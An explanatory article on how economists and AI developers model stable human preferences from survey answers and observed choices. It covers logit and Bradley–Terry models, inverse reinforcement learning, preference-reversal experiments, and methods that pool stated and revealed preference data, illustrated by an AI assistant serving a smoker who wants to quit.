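# Modelling stable human preferences from what people say and what they do

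## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and models of both

A preference model is a description, usually numerical, of what a person wants. Others can use it to predict that person's choices or to choose on their behalf. Economists have long built such models to forecast demand and judge policies. AI developers now build them too, because a system that books someone's travel or orders their shopping needs a description of what that person would like. The evidence comes mostly from what people say and what they do, and these often conflict.

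Of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Adult Smoking Cessation*. About half (53.3%) tried, and 8.8% quit. Suppose a smoker who hasn't quit tells her AI assistant that she wants to stop, but also has it add a carton of cigarettes to her weekly order. If the assistant infers her preference from her orders, it will conclude that she prefers smoking and that it should help by finding her a cheaper carton. If it goes by what she says, it should perhaps leave the carton off, and she may well be furious when the delivery comes.

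### Words and choices as evidence

A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or value, in a survey, an instruction or a conversation. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's actual choices.

Revealed preference goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who complained in a 1938 article in *Economica* that theories of consumer choice still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Earlier economists had explained purchases by the utility, roughly the pleasure, that goods gave the buyer. They had no good way to measure that pleasure apart from the purchases, so the explanation was circular. Samuelson proposed to start from choices alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another basket cost no more, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Her choices must also be consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's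 entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the usual condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she chooses X when Y is available, she must not choose Y and reject X from any other menu that contains both.

Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view, and philosophers still argue about whether a preference is a state of mind or just a pattern in choices. If it is only a pattern in choices, the smoker has no conflict. She prefers to smoke, and she also often says she wants to quit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways to interpret such statements, as further behaviour or as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind. An assistant could use "I want to quit" to predict her behaviour under either interpretation, but it has a reason to act on the statement only if the statement is evidence of what she wants.

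The standard complaint about stated preferences is that people who answer a survey don't have to pay or give up anything to make their answers true. Researchers call the resulting gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a two-part review, lists many definitions of the term, several of which refer to this lack of commitment. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* pooled 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and found that people overstate what they would pay for a good by a factor of two, though other pooled estimates put the typical overstatement closer to a third. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may also answer dishonestly, or answer differently when the wording changes.

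Choices are at least real, but they depend on much besides preference. Nicotine addiction keeps people buying cigarettes. People also make mistakes and act on beliefs that may be false, and they can choose only from the options they have. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that someone's surroundings, or a trade-off against another value, may lead them to act in ways that do not match what they care about. Of the American smokers who tried to quit in 2022, only 38.3% used counselling or medication. An assistant that saw only shopping records could not tell whether the rest had declined treatment or had never been offered it. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* makes a similar criticism of market data in general. The analyst often does not know which options the buyer considered or what the rejected ones were like, and real markets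 may offer too little variety to show how buyers weigh one feature against another. Survey experiments rely on answers that commit people to nothing, but they let the researcher choose the options.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). The numbers need not measure pleasure or any other mental state. If only the order matters, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to utilities of 300, 20 and 1.

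A person's ranking of outcomes can be represented by numbers only if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B for her and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Real people violate both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A person may be unable to rank the two, which is different from being indifferent between them.

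The classic problem for transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A utility function cannot represent these preferences, because assigning equal utility to every pair of neighbours would mean assigning equal utility to all 1,000 cups.

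Economists often treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and the best-known argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A plus 10 cents, then B for C, then A for B, each time for another 10 cents. She accepts all three trades and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, which critics dispute. It shows at most that such preferences are expensive, and people may still have them. A modeller who fits a utility function to this collector's choices will still get a ranking of the stamps, with the cycle treated as noise.

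### The logit choice rule

People also choose differently on different days from the same menu. A bare utility function has no room for this, since the option with the higher number wins every time. The usual repair is the logit choice rule, which machine learning researchers call softmax. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / sum of exp(U(b)) over all options b.

Under the logit rule, a person choosing between two options with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 2.718 / 3.718, which is about 73%. Utilities of 11 and 10 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Utilities of 2 and 0 give 88%. So in the logit rule, unlike in a plain ranking, how far apart two options are has a meaning. Many versions also divide every utility by a noise scale, usually written σ. When σ is tiny, the person nearly always picks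 the best option, and when it is huge, she chooses almost at random.

Modellers mostly use the rule in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. For two options, the utility difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If the smoker lights up on nine of every ten breaks, the utility of smoking is ln(9), or about 2.2 units, above that of abstaining. If she also picks a smoke-free month over a month of smoking in nine out of ten survey questions, the same calculation puts abstaining 2.2 units above smoking. Analysts apply this family of models to both kinds of data, but the formula does not determine which of the two results describes her.

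The formula also does not explain why she sometimes takes the option with the lower number. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the economists' account, which builds on work by Daniel McFadden in 1973. In this account, she always picks what is best for her at that moment, but each option's value includes a part that she can see and the analyst cannot. If those hidden parts follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the analyst sees choices that match the logit rule exactly. AI researchers often derive the same rule by assuming that the chooser maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading her choices around, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Rawat and Rust find this odd as psychology, since it is unclear why anyone should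 care how random their own behaviour is. Other researchers simply call the person "noisily rational". So when the smoker does not light up on the tenth break, perhaps something made abstaining better for her just then, or perhaps it was noise, and the choice frequencies are the same in either case.

### Learning a reward function

A cigarette has consequences long after the break is over, so a model of smoking has to deal with choices over time. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that does this: a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, r(s, a), plays the part of the utility function and gives a number to each action a in each situation s. The full value of an action adds what comes later:

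Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next situation),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In the common version, the modeller proposes a reward function, works out the Q values it implies, and uses them in place of U in the logit rule. This gives a probability for each action the person took. The modeller then adjusts the reward function to make the observed actions as likely as possible. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the result may not be the only answer.

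*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions engineers who watch expert pilots fly a helicopter and shop analysts who study coupon use. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how travellers trade traffic and distance against features such as hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Routes suit the method well, though, because few drivers wish they did not want the route they take.

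Chatbot training uses a version of the same rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Li counts among the methods that rest on human preferences, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule with two options. If the current scores are 1 and 0, the model predicts that raters will pick the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. When a rater picks the other one, training moves the two scores closer together. It is not obvious whether these comparisons are evidence of stated or revealed preferences. The rater makes a real choice but does not have to rely on the chosen answer, and in that respect the comparison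 looks more like a survey question than a purchase.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), economists try to recover people's objectives from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and compute what to do. People who build an assistant have to do both. If they misestimate the smoker's reward function, the assistant will order the wrong things.

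### What it means for a preference to be stable

A preference can be stable in the sense that a person gives the same answer when asked again. People often give a different answer, but under the logit rule they would sometimes do so even if nothing about them had changed. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, a person asked on two independent occasions gives the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that their preference has changed.

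"Stable" can also mean that options keep their order across different menus and wordings. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket when the alternative is nothing, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. Her ranking has flipped if the outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", but not if one of them is "taking the last piece of fruit", which she avoids out of politeness. Whether her preferences count as stable therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people construct many overall preferences when someone elicits them, under the influence of the framing. If they are right, those preferences had no earlier ranking for a model to recover.

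Philosophers tend to care most about whether a preference survives reflection. Richard Arneson (1989) defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". The smoker's wish to quit probably passes this test, and her taste for cigarettes may not, even if she has bought the same brand every week for twenty years. But nobody has an easy way to find out what a given person would prefer under such conditions. Franklin and colleagues also object that choosing calm deliberation as the test already relies on a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to want cigarettes. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues want models to include meta-preferences,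 but warn that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

Many writers would say the smoker's craving comes from system 1, a label for fast, automatic decision processes, and her plan to quit from system 2, a label for slow, deliberate ones. Psychologists dispute whether two such systems exist, so the terms are safest as shorthand for two ways of deciding. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly enough to cover automatic likings as well as reflective ones, so by their definition the craving and the plan both count as her preferences.

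## When the same person gives different answers

One changed answer is weak evidence that a preference has changed, so it helps to ask the same question repeatedly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred people who should get a kidney, and collected up to ten answers to the same question from each person.

### Ten answers to one question

Each question described two hypothetical patients who needed a kidney when only one was available. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes. They answered 60 such questions in a session and could return for up to four more sessions, about two days apart. Six questions came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the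 left-right position of the patients so that nobody would recognise a repeat.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out. On average, they gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

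Those percentages indicate more inconsistency than they seem to, because the measure is the share of answers that differ from the one a person gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin for each of her ten answers would usually get an uneven split, such as six to four, so she would score about 38% on average, not 50%.

People were less steady on questions that were hard for them, when they weighed many facts, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the instability is not just random noise, but the link with difficulty doesn't show that. Under the logit rule, a hard question is one where the two options have nearly equal utility, so even a person whose preferences never change will flip more often on it. A departure rate of 6% corresponds to a utility difference of about 2.8 units, and a rate of 20% to about 1.4.

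### Change of mind or noise

A better test is whether people's answers drift over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logit model for each person and session, giving each of the eight facts a weight. They checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same prediction about 10,000 random pairs of patients, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the gap between the sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so the models would differ somewhat even if the person's preferences never changed. But this error would affect neighbouring and distant sessions alike, so the decline suggests that some people's preferences were changing.

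The researchers split the participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their fitted models were. Both were unsteady in 153 people and steady in 147. The researchers then trained AI models to predict answers withheld from training. With a separate neural network for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. The gap was only 5 points with GPT-2, a small, old language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors than the personal networks in every group.

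Much of that gap is unsurprising, because random variation in a person's answers can't be predicted. But noise alone would make the error high and constant. In the unsteady group, the error of the personal networks grew with the number of questions since training, so a model of these people went out of date within days. This growth was statistically significant in three of the four tests and fell just short of significance in the fourth.

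It is much harder to say whether a model should follow these changes. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from something like further reflection or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from tiredness or wandering attention. They found that people with steady answers relied more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. These people may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI should give their later answers more weight, or they may have been getting tired and skipping the other seven facts, in which case it should rely on the earlier ones. People with unsteady answers went on using many facts, perhaps because they had not made up their minds or because they thought each case deserved a fresh look. In both groups, the choices are the same under either explanation, which Keswani and colleagues see as a fundamental limitation of learning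 preferences from choices.

Franklin and colleagues suggest instead that a change in preference is legitimate if it came about in a way the person accepts. They call people's preferences about how their own preferences form "preference-change preferences". Most people, for example, would accept a change that came from learning but object to one that came from subliminal advertising, even if they ended up wanting the same thing. But a record of clicks doesn't show how the change came about either, so someone has to ask the person.

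Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting people's reasons. In their own study, participants rated how much each fact had influenced them after the fifth session. The ratings fitted the choices worst among the people whose answers were steadiest, because these people relied on few facts but named many. The difference between groups was borderline, and it disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of rating them. Still, asking for reasons reintroduces the gap between what people say and what they do. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients over a period of days, so the study can't show how much doctors' views shift over years.

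### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The kidney questions kept the same form throughout. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, got much larger inconsistencies by changing the form of the question. They showed people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The riskier bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

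The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. If people used the same ranking in both tasks, they would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

People's prices often contradicted their choices. In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 127 of them (73%) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The table shows the share of choices that people's prices later contradicted, calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

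| Experiment | Prices and stakes | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 people) | Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 2 (66 people) | Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 3 (14 people) | Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Participants answered everything three times, heard their first two answers before giving the last, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least the participant's price. Otherwise, the participant played the bet. Someone who asked too much might miss a good offer, and someone who asked too little might have to sell too cheaply.

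Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether slips could explain the results. Suppose that each person has one true favourite in each pair, the same in both tasks, but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the share of cases in which the safer bet is the true favourite. In the first experiment people chose the safer bet and priced it higher in 8.5% of cases (a), chose it and priced it lower in 42.5% (b), chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher in 3.1% (c), and favoured the riskier bet both times in 45.9% (d). Under the slip model,

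p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)),

which comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, the value it takes when p is one half. The other two experiments gave impossible values as well, so this kind of error can't be the whole explanation.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points all three times he was asked. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. His answers to each question hardly varied, but he ranked the bets in opposite orders when choosing and when pricing.

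A dealer could exploit the student much as one exploited the stamp collector. The dealer sells him the riskier bet for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. The student has then lost 150 points and has neither bet. In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had shown reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how such a scheme would work. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

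The reversals probably arise because people price bets in a different way from how they choose between them. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little, whereas someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature. In the first experiment, students priced the riskier bets at $3.56 more than their average payout, and the safer bets at 7 cents less. The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets with more varied amounts. A larger prize on the riskier bet raised its price relative to the safer bet's but had no effect on which bet people chose. A larger possible loss made people less likely to choose the riskier bet but didn't affect the prices.

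Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) repeated the work with several changes of method, and as Collins and James (2015) note, the reversals persisted through all of them. Grether and Plott also reported that paying people made reversals more common, though later work casts doubt on the measure they used for that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later concluded that the main cause is a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. They attributed most of this failure to people overpricing long shots.

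### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists take reversals like these as evidence that people construct preferences when asked about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. People view a medical treatment more favorably when a doctor gives the survival rate than when she gives the mortality rate, although the two carry the same information. After making a choice, people also tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less than they did before, especially if their first preference was weak. The kidney study may therefore have produced some of the stability it measured, since people had to take a position 60 times in each session.

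If so, the student had one preference when he chose and another when he set a price, and there is no more reason to call one his real preference than the other.

One reply is that people do have a stable core of preferences, which every method measures with error. The slip model is an unusually simple version of this idea because it treats slips as equally likely in either direction. Another version gives the student a fixed value for each bet, assumes that pricing inflates the value of big prizes, and adds some random noise. This version easily produces the reversals. Collins and James explain reversals by the form of the response together with random choice. Some experiments that repeated the tasks with feedback also found the two kinds of reversal about equally often, which is what plain slips would produce.

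In the first experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked the students how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high when the students' prices contradicted their choices. This suggests that the students were not simply close to indifferent between bets worth the same on average, and so easily flipped by a small nudge.

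The construction account and the stable-core account can both fit the reversals, but they differ on whether one of the answers was wrong. Saying that people overprice long shots means judging the price against some other standard, such as the choice. Someone could equally use the price as the standard and say that people give big prizes too little weight when they choose. A modeller who assumes a stable core has to decide which method distorts it, and the reversals don't show which one does. A stable core also seems more plausible for some preferences than for others. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe broad values such as security and benevolence as fairly persistent, and momentary wants as much less so.

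### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008 working paper, published 2009), Bernheim and Rangel avoid deciding which answer is the true one. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. In symbols, x P* y if y is missing from C(X, d) for every menu X that contains both options and every circumstance d, where C(X, d) is the set of options the person would choose from X in d. Circumstances include when the choice is made, how the options are presented and which option is the default.

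Suppose the smoker lets her assistant hand out her cigarettes for the evening. She can have none, two or ten. The table shows what she would pick from each menu when deciding in the morning, in the evening, and in the evening with friends smoking around her.

| Menu | Morning | Evening | Evening, friends smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or two | None | Two | Two |
| None or ten | None | None | Ten |
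| Two or ten | Two | Two | Two |
| None, two or ten | None | Two | Two |

If only her morning choices count, the rule ranks none above two and both above ten. Once her evening choices count too, the assistant can no longer rank none against two, because she sometimes picks each when the other is on offer. Ten still ranks below both. When the assistant adds the choices she makes among smoking friends, it can no longer rank none above ten either, because she has now taken ten when she could have had none. Only the ranking of two above ten is left. Adding circumstances can never create a new ranking under this rule, because it can add conflicts but not remove them.

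The smoker has time-inconsistent preferences, since she plans one thing for the evening and chooses another when it comes, with no new information. Bernheim and Rangel give priority to neither her morning plan nor her evening choice. When a person has a consistent ranking in each circumstance and could face every menu in every circumstance, Bernheim and Rangel's rule amounts to requiring unanimity. The assistant could then call a change an improvement only if the smoker's morning and evening rankings agreed that it was. The rule doesn't assume that she has separate morning and evening selves.

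If the person picks an option from a menu in any circumstance that counts, the rule never ranks another option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. The rule also never produces a cycle, as the student with the bets illustrates. Given two options at a time, he would keep the riskier bet rather than take 475 points, give up the safer bet for 475 points, and choose the safer bet over the riskier one, which makes a cycle. If he is offered all three at once, he has to take one, and whichever he takes, he would have chosen one of the others over it in a pair. The rule can't rank that other option above the one he took, which removes one of the three rankings that made up the cycle.

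Someone still has to separate the options from the circumstances. A finer description would remove the contradiction, as with Erna and the last apple. But if "two cigarettes, chosen in the morning" and "two cigarettes, chosen in the evening" were different options, the smoker's choices would give the assistant no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option, but "chosen by her in the evening" would not and belongs to the circumstances. They accept that other analysts may separate the two differently.

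Noise is a bigger problem for a rule built on the word "never". Suppose someone departs from her usual answer at random 6% of the time, the lowest average rate in the kidney study. The probability that she gives her usual answer in all ten repetitions is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. If she departs from it 20% of the time, the probability falls to 11%. A modeller who applied the rule literally would therefore lose almost half of this person's rankings at the 6% rate and about nine in ten at the 20% rate, even if her preferences never changed. Replacing "never" with "rarely" would save many of these rankings, but the modeller would then have to pick a threshold and overrule some of the person's choices.

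Bernheim and Rangel give a different reason for leaving out a choice: evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she missed some information or misremembered a fact. Americans in Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know the traffic comes from the right, and this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel also cite their earlier work on addiction, which argued from neuroscience that cues linked to a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. If that is right, the assistant can leave out the choices the smoker made around friends who smoke, and smoking none again ranks above smoking ten.

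Bernheim and Rangel think we can't resolve the conflict by asking her which of her choices should count. She would have to answer at some particular time. If she answers in the morning, she is at the same distance from the cigarettes as when she made her morning choices, so her answer can't show that this is the right distance to choose from. Her answer is also just another choice, and it can conflict with other choices she makes about which choices should count.

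### The inner rational agent

When behavioural economists find inconsistent choices, they often delete some as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. According to Thoma (2020), they assume that people who behave inconsistently still have consistent "latent" preferences, which economists can use to measure their welfare. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the whole approach. They argue that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent with well-ordered preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They consider this model psychologically and philosophically problematic.

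The student and his two bets show how hard it is to do without such an agent. If he had perfect attention and made no arithmetic errors, he would know that the bets are worth 386 and 385 points on average, a difference too small to settle the choice. He would also need some attitude to risk, and that seems to depend on whether he is choosing or setting a price. Correct reasoning alone doesn't give him one true ranking, so an economist who insists that he would still have one is assuming that something else in him produces it.

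Economists who correct choices usually deny that they need an inner agent. They can say that a claim about what someone would choose with better information is about the same person in different conditions. The tourist at the kerb is a good case for them, because one fact about traffic explains his mistake and he would agree at once. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defended purified preferences. He questioned whether the idea lacked a psychological basis and evidence, and whether policy should aim only to make choosing easier. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* by clarifying which economists they meant, and granted that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

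Bernheim instead defines welfare by choices and makes no claim about hidden objectives. The assistant then ranks two cigarettes above ten because the smoker never takes ten when she could have two, and it needs no theory of what she truly wants. This works well as long as nobody deletes any choices. Each deletion has to rest on a claim that the choice was an error, and some of these claims are much safer than others. To discount the tourist's step into the road, an economist needs to know which way the traffic runs, but discounting the cigarettes the smoker takes among friends requires a view about how her brain ought to value cigarettes when it is working properly. That view is close to the inner agent that Infante and colleagues criticise.

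An assistant that keeps all of her choices avoids the objection but gets less guidance from them. It still has to decide how many cigarettes to give her tonight, and the rule doesn't rank none against two. It could weight her morning and evening choices and combine them, as the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed for conflicting preferences, but her choices don't determine the weights.

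## Fitting one model to survey answers and observed choices

An assistant with both the smoker's survey answers and her shopping records must decide how much weight to give each. Transport economists have a method for estimating these weights from the data. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) proposed fitting one model to both the trips people make and what they say they intend to do, while allowing for biases and random errors in what they say.

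Planners want the survey answers because observed trips can't show how people would respond to a service that doesn't exist yet. Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) had the same problem with cars, because few households had ever owned an electric one. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, they combined the cars that California households chose with survey choices among petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles. Surveys also help with existing services. Longer trips usually take more time and cost more money, so it is hard to tell from trips alone whether the time or the cost puts travellers off.

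### One utility function, two noise levels

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set out the method with two equations. The utility of an option is

U = β·x + α·w + noise (in an observed choice)

U = β·x + γ·z + noise (in a survey answer).

Here x lists the features that matter in both settings, such as time and cost, and β is how much the traveller cares about each. The same β appears in both equations, so the model uses one set of trade-offs for both real trips and survey answers. The variable w covers whatever affects only real trips, and z covers whatever affects only survey answers, including biases and any service that exists only in the survey.

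The noise can differ in size between the two equations. The scale parameter, μ, is the standard deviation of the noise in observed choices divided by the standard deviation of the noise in survey answers. If survey answers are twice as noisy, μ is 0.5. Under the logit choice rule, this difference in noise multiplies every utility in the survey by μ. Someone who fits a model to the survey alone therefore gets μ times β and cannot separate the two. A small coefficient could mean that people don't care much about a feature or that they answered carelessly.

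The analyst can estimate μ and β together from both datasets by finding the values that maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities of all the observed choices and survey answers. A source with more observations or less noise has more influence on the estimates, so the analyst doesn't have to weight the sources by hand.

Suppose observed choices give coefficients of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per dollar. A minute of travel time saved is then worth 0.10/0.50, or 20 cents, so an hour is worth $12. The table compares this with two possible surveys.

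| Data | Per minute | Per dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | −0.10 | −0.50 | $12 |
| Survey A | −0.05 | −0.25 | $12 |
| Survey B | −0.05 | −0.10 | $30 |

Both coefficients in survey A are half the observed ones, so a μ of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference. People make the same trade-off in both settings, so the analyst can pool these data, but their choices are more erratic in the survey. If two trains cost the same and one is 20 minutes faster, people would take the faster one 88% of the time in real life and 73% of the time in the survey.

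In survey B, matching the time coefficient requires a μ of 0.5 and matching the cost coefficient requires 0.2, so no single μ fits both. The value of an hour is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. Scale cancels out of this ratio, so a difference in scale cannot explain the gap between $12 and $30.

### Testing whether the data can be pooled

Real estimates are never exactly proportional, so analysts need a test to tell survey A from survey B. They fit the observed choices alone, then the survey alone, then both together with shared coefficients and a scale parameter. The test statistic is

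2 × (log-likelihood of choices alone + log-likelihood of survey alone − log-likelihood of the joint model).

The separate models always fit at least as well as the pooled one because they have more free parameters. If people really have the same trade-offs in both settings, the statistic is usually small and roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of shared coefficients minus one, because the pooled model also estimates a scale parameter. If time and cost are the only shared coefficients, an analyst would reject pooling at the usual 5% level when the statistic is above 3.84. Survey A would give a statistic of zero. Survey B's statistic would grow with the number of respondents, and with very few it might fall below 3.84.

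Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese rail corridor where four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. These cost no more than ordinary ones and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch to rail if more trains had them. The researchers asked bus and car passengers to rank rail, bus and car under several scenarios, including one with 13 high-grade trains a day.

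The estimated value of time on business trips was about $10 an hour from observed choices, $3 from the survey and $4 from the joint model, which used 434 survey answers and 255 observed trips. These values are rough, since none of the three time coefficients differed significantly from zero. The scale parameter was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the two sources seemed about equally noisy.

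Morikawa and colleagues took this as a sign that the random parts of the two models had about the same variance, but similar noise doesn't imply similar trade-offs. The log-likelihoods they report give a pooling statistic of 14.3 for four shared coefficients, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8. The figure is approximate because the formula treats all the answers as independent, although each person answered several survey questions. Still, it suggests that the survey answers and observed choices reflected different trade-offs, which the joint model treated as the same.

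For the forecast, the researchers used the equation for observed choices and added the survey's estimate of how much people liked the high-grade trains. They predicted about 289,000 more rail trips a year, raising rail's share from 73.5% to 77.4%. The model's almost perfect match to the current shares of rail, bus and car is not evidence for the forecast, because the researchers had used the observed choices to fit a constant for the baseline appeal of each way of travelling.

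### How far people overstate what they would pay

Survey B shows hypothetical bias, because people give up dollars too easily when prices are imaginary. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average, so survey B's factor of 2.5 is not unusual.

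Later estimates are mostly lower. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* put the factor at two. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found an average overstatement of only 21% in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which covered 77 studies and more than 20,000 observations each of hypothetical and real payments. Some of the gap probably comes from the goods studied, since it is easier to say what you would pay for a familiar product than for cleaner air, which is not sold in shops. A few experiments with very large overstatements also pull up some of the averages.

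Dividing every survey answer by the same number won't correct the bias, because the bias varies by product. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for expensive products and for specialty goods. In the rail survey, the bias went the other way, with answers implying a lower value of time than people's actual trips did.

Researchers also try to prevent the bias by warning people about it before they answer, a technique they call cheap talk. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve articles that tested such warnings and published the wording. Only three found that the warning clearly worked.

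### Using answers to sort people

A survey can be useful even if its answers are badly biased. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers to infer what kind of person each respondent is, and actual choices to learn what such people do. In its example, two job-seekers say how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, and the other says 90% if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but the second clearly cares more about pay.

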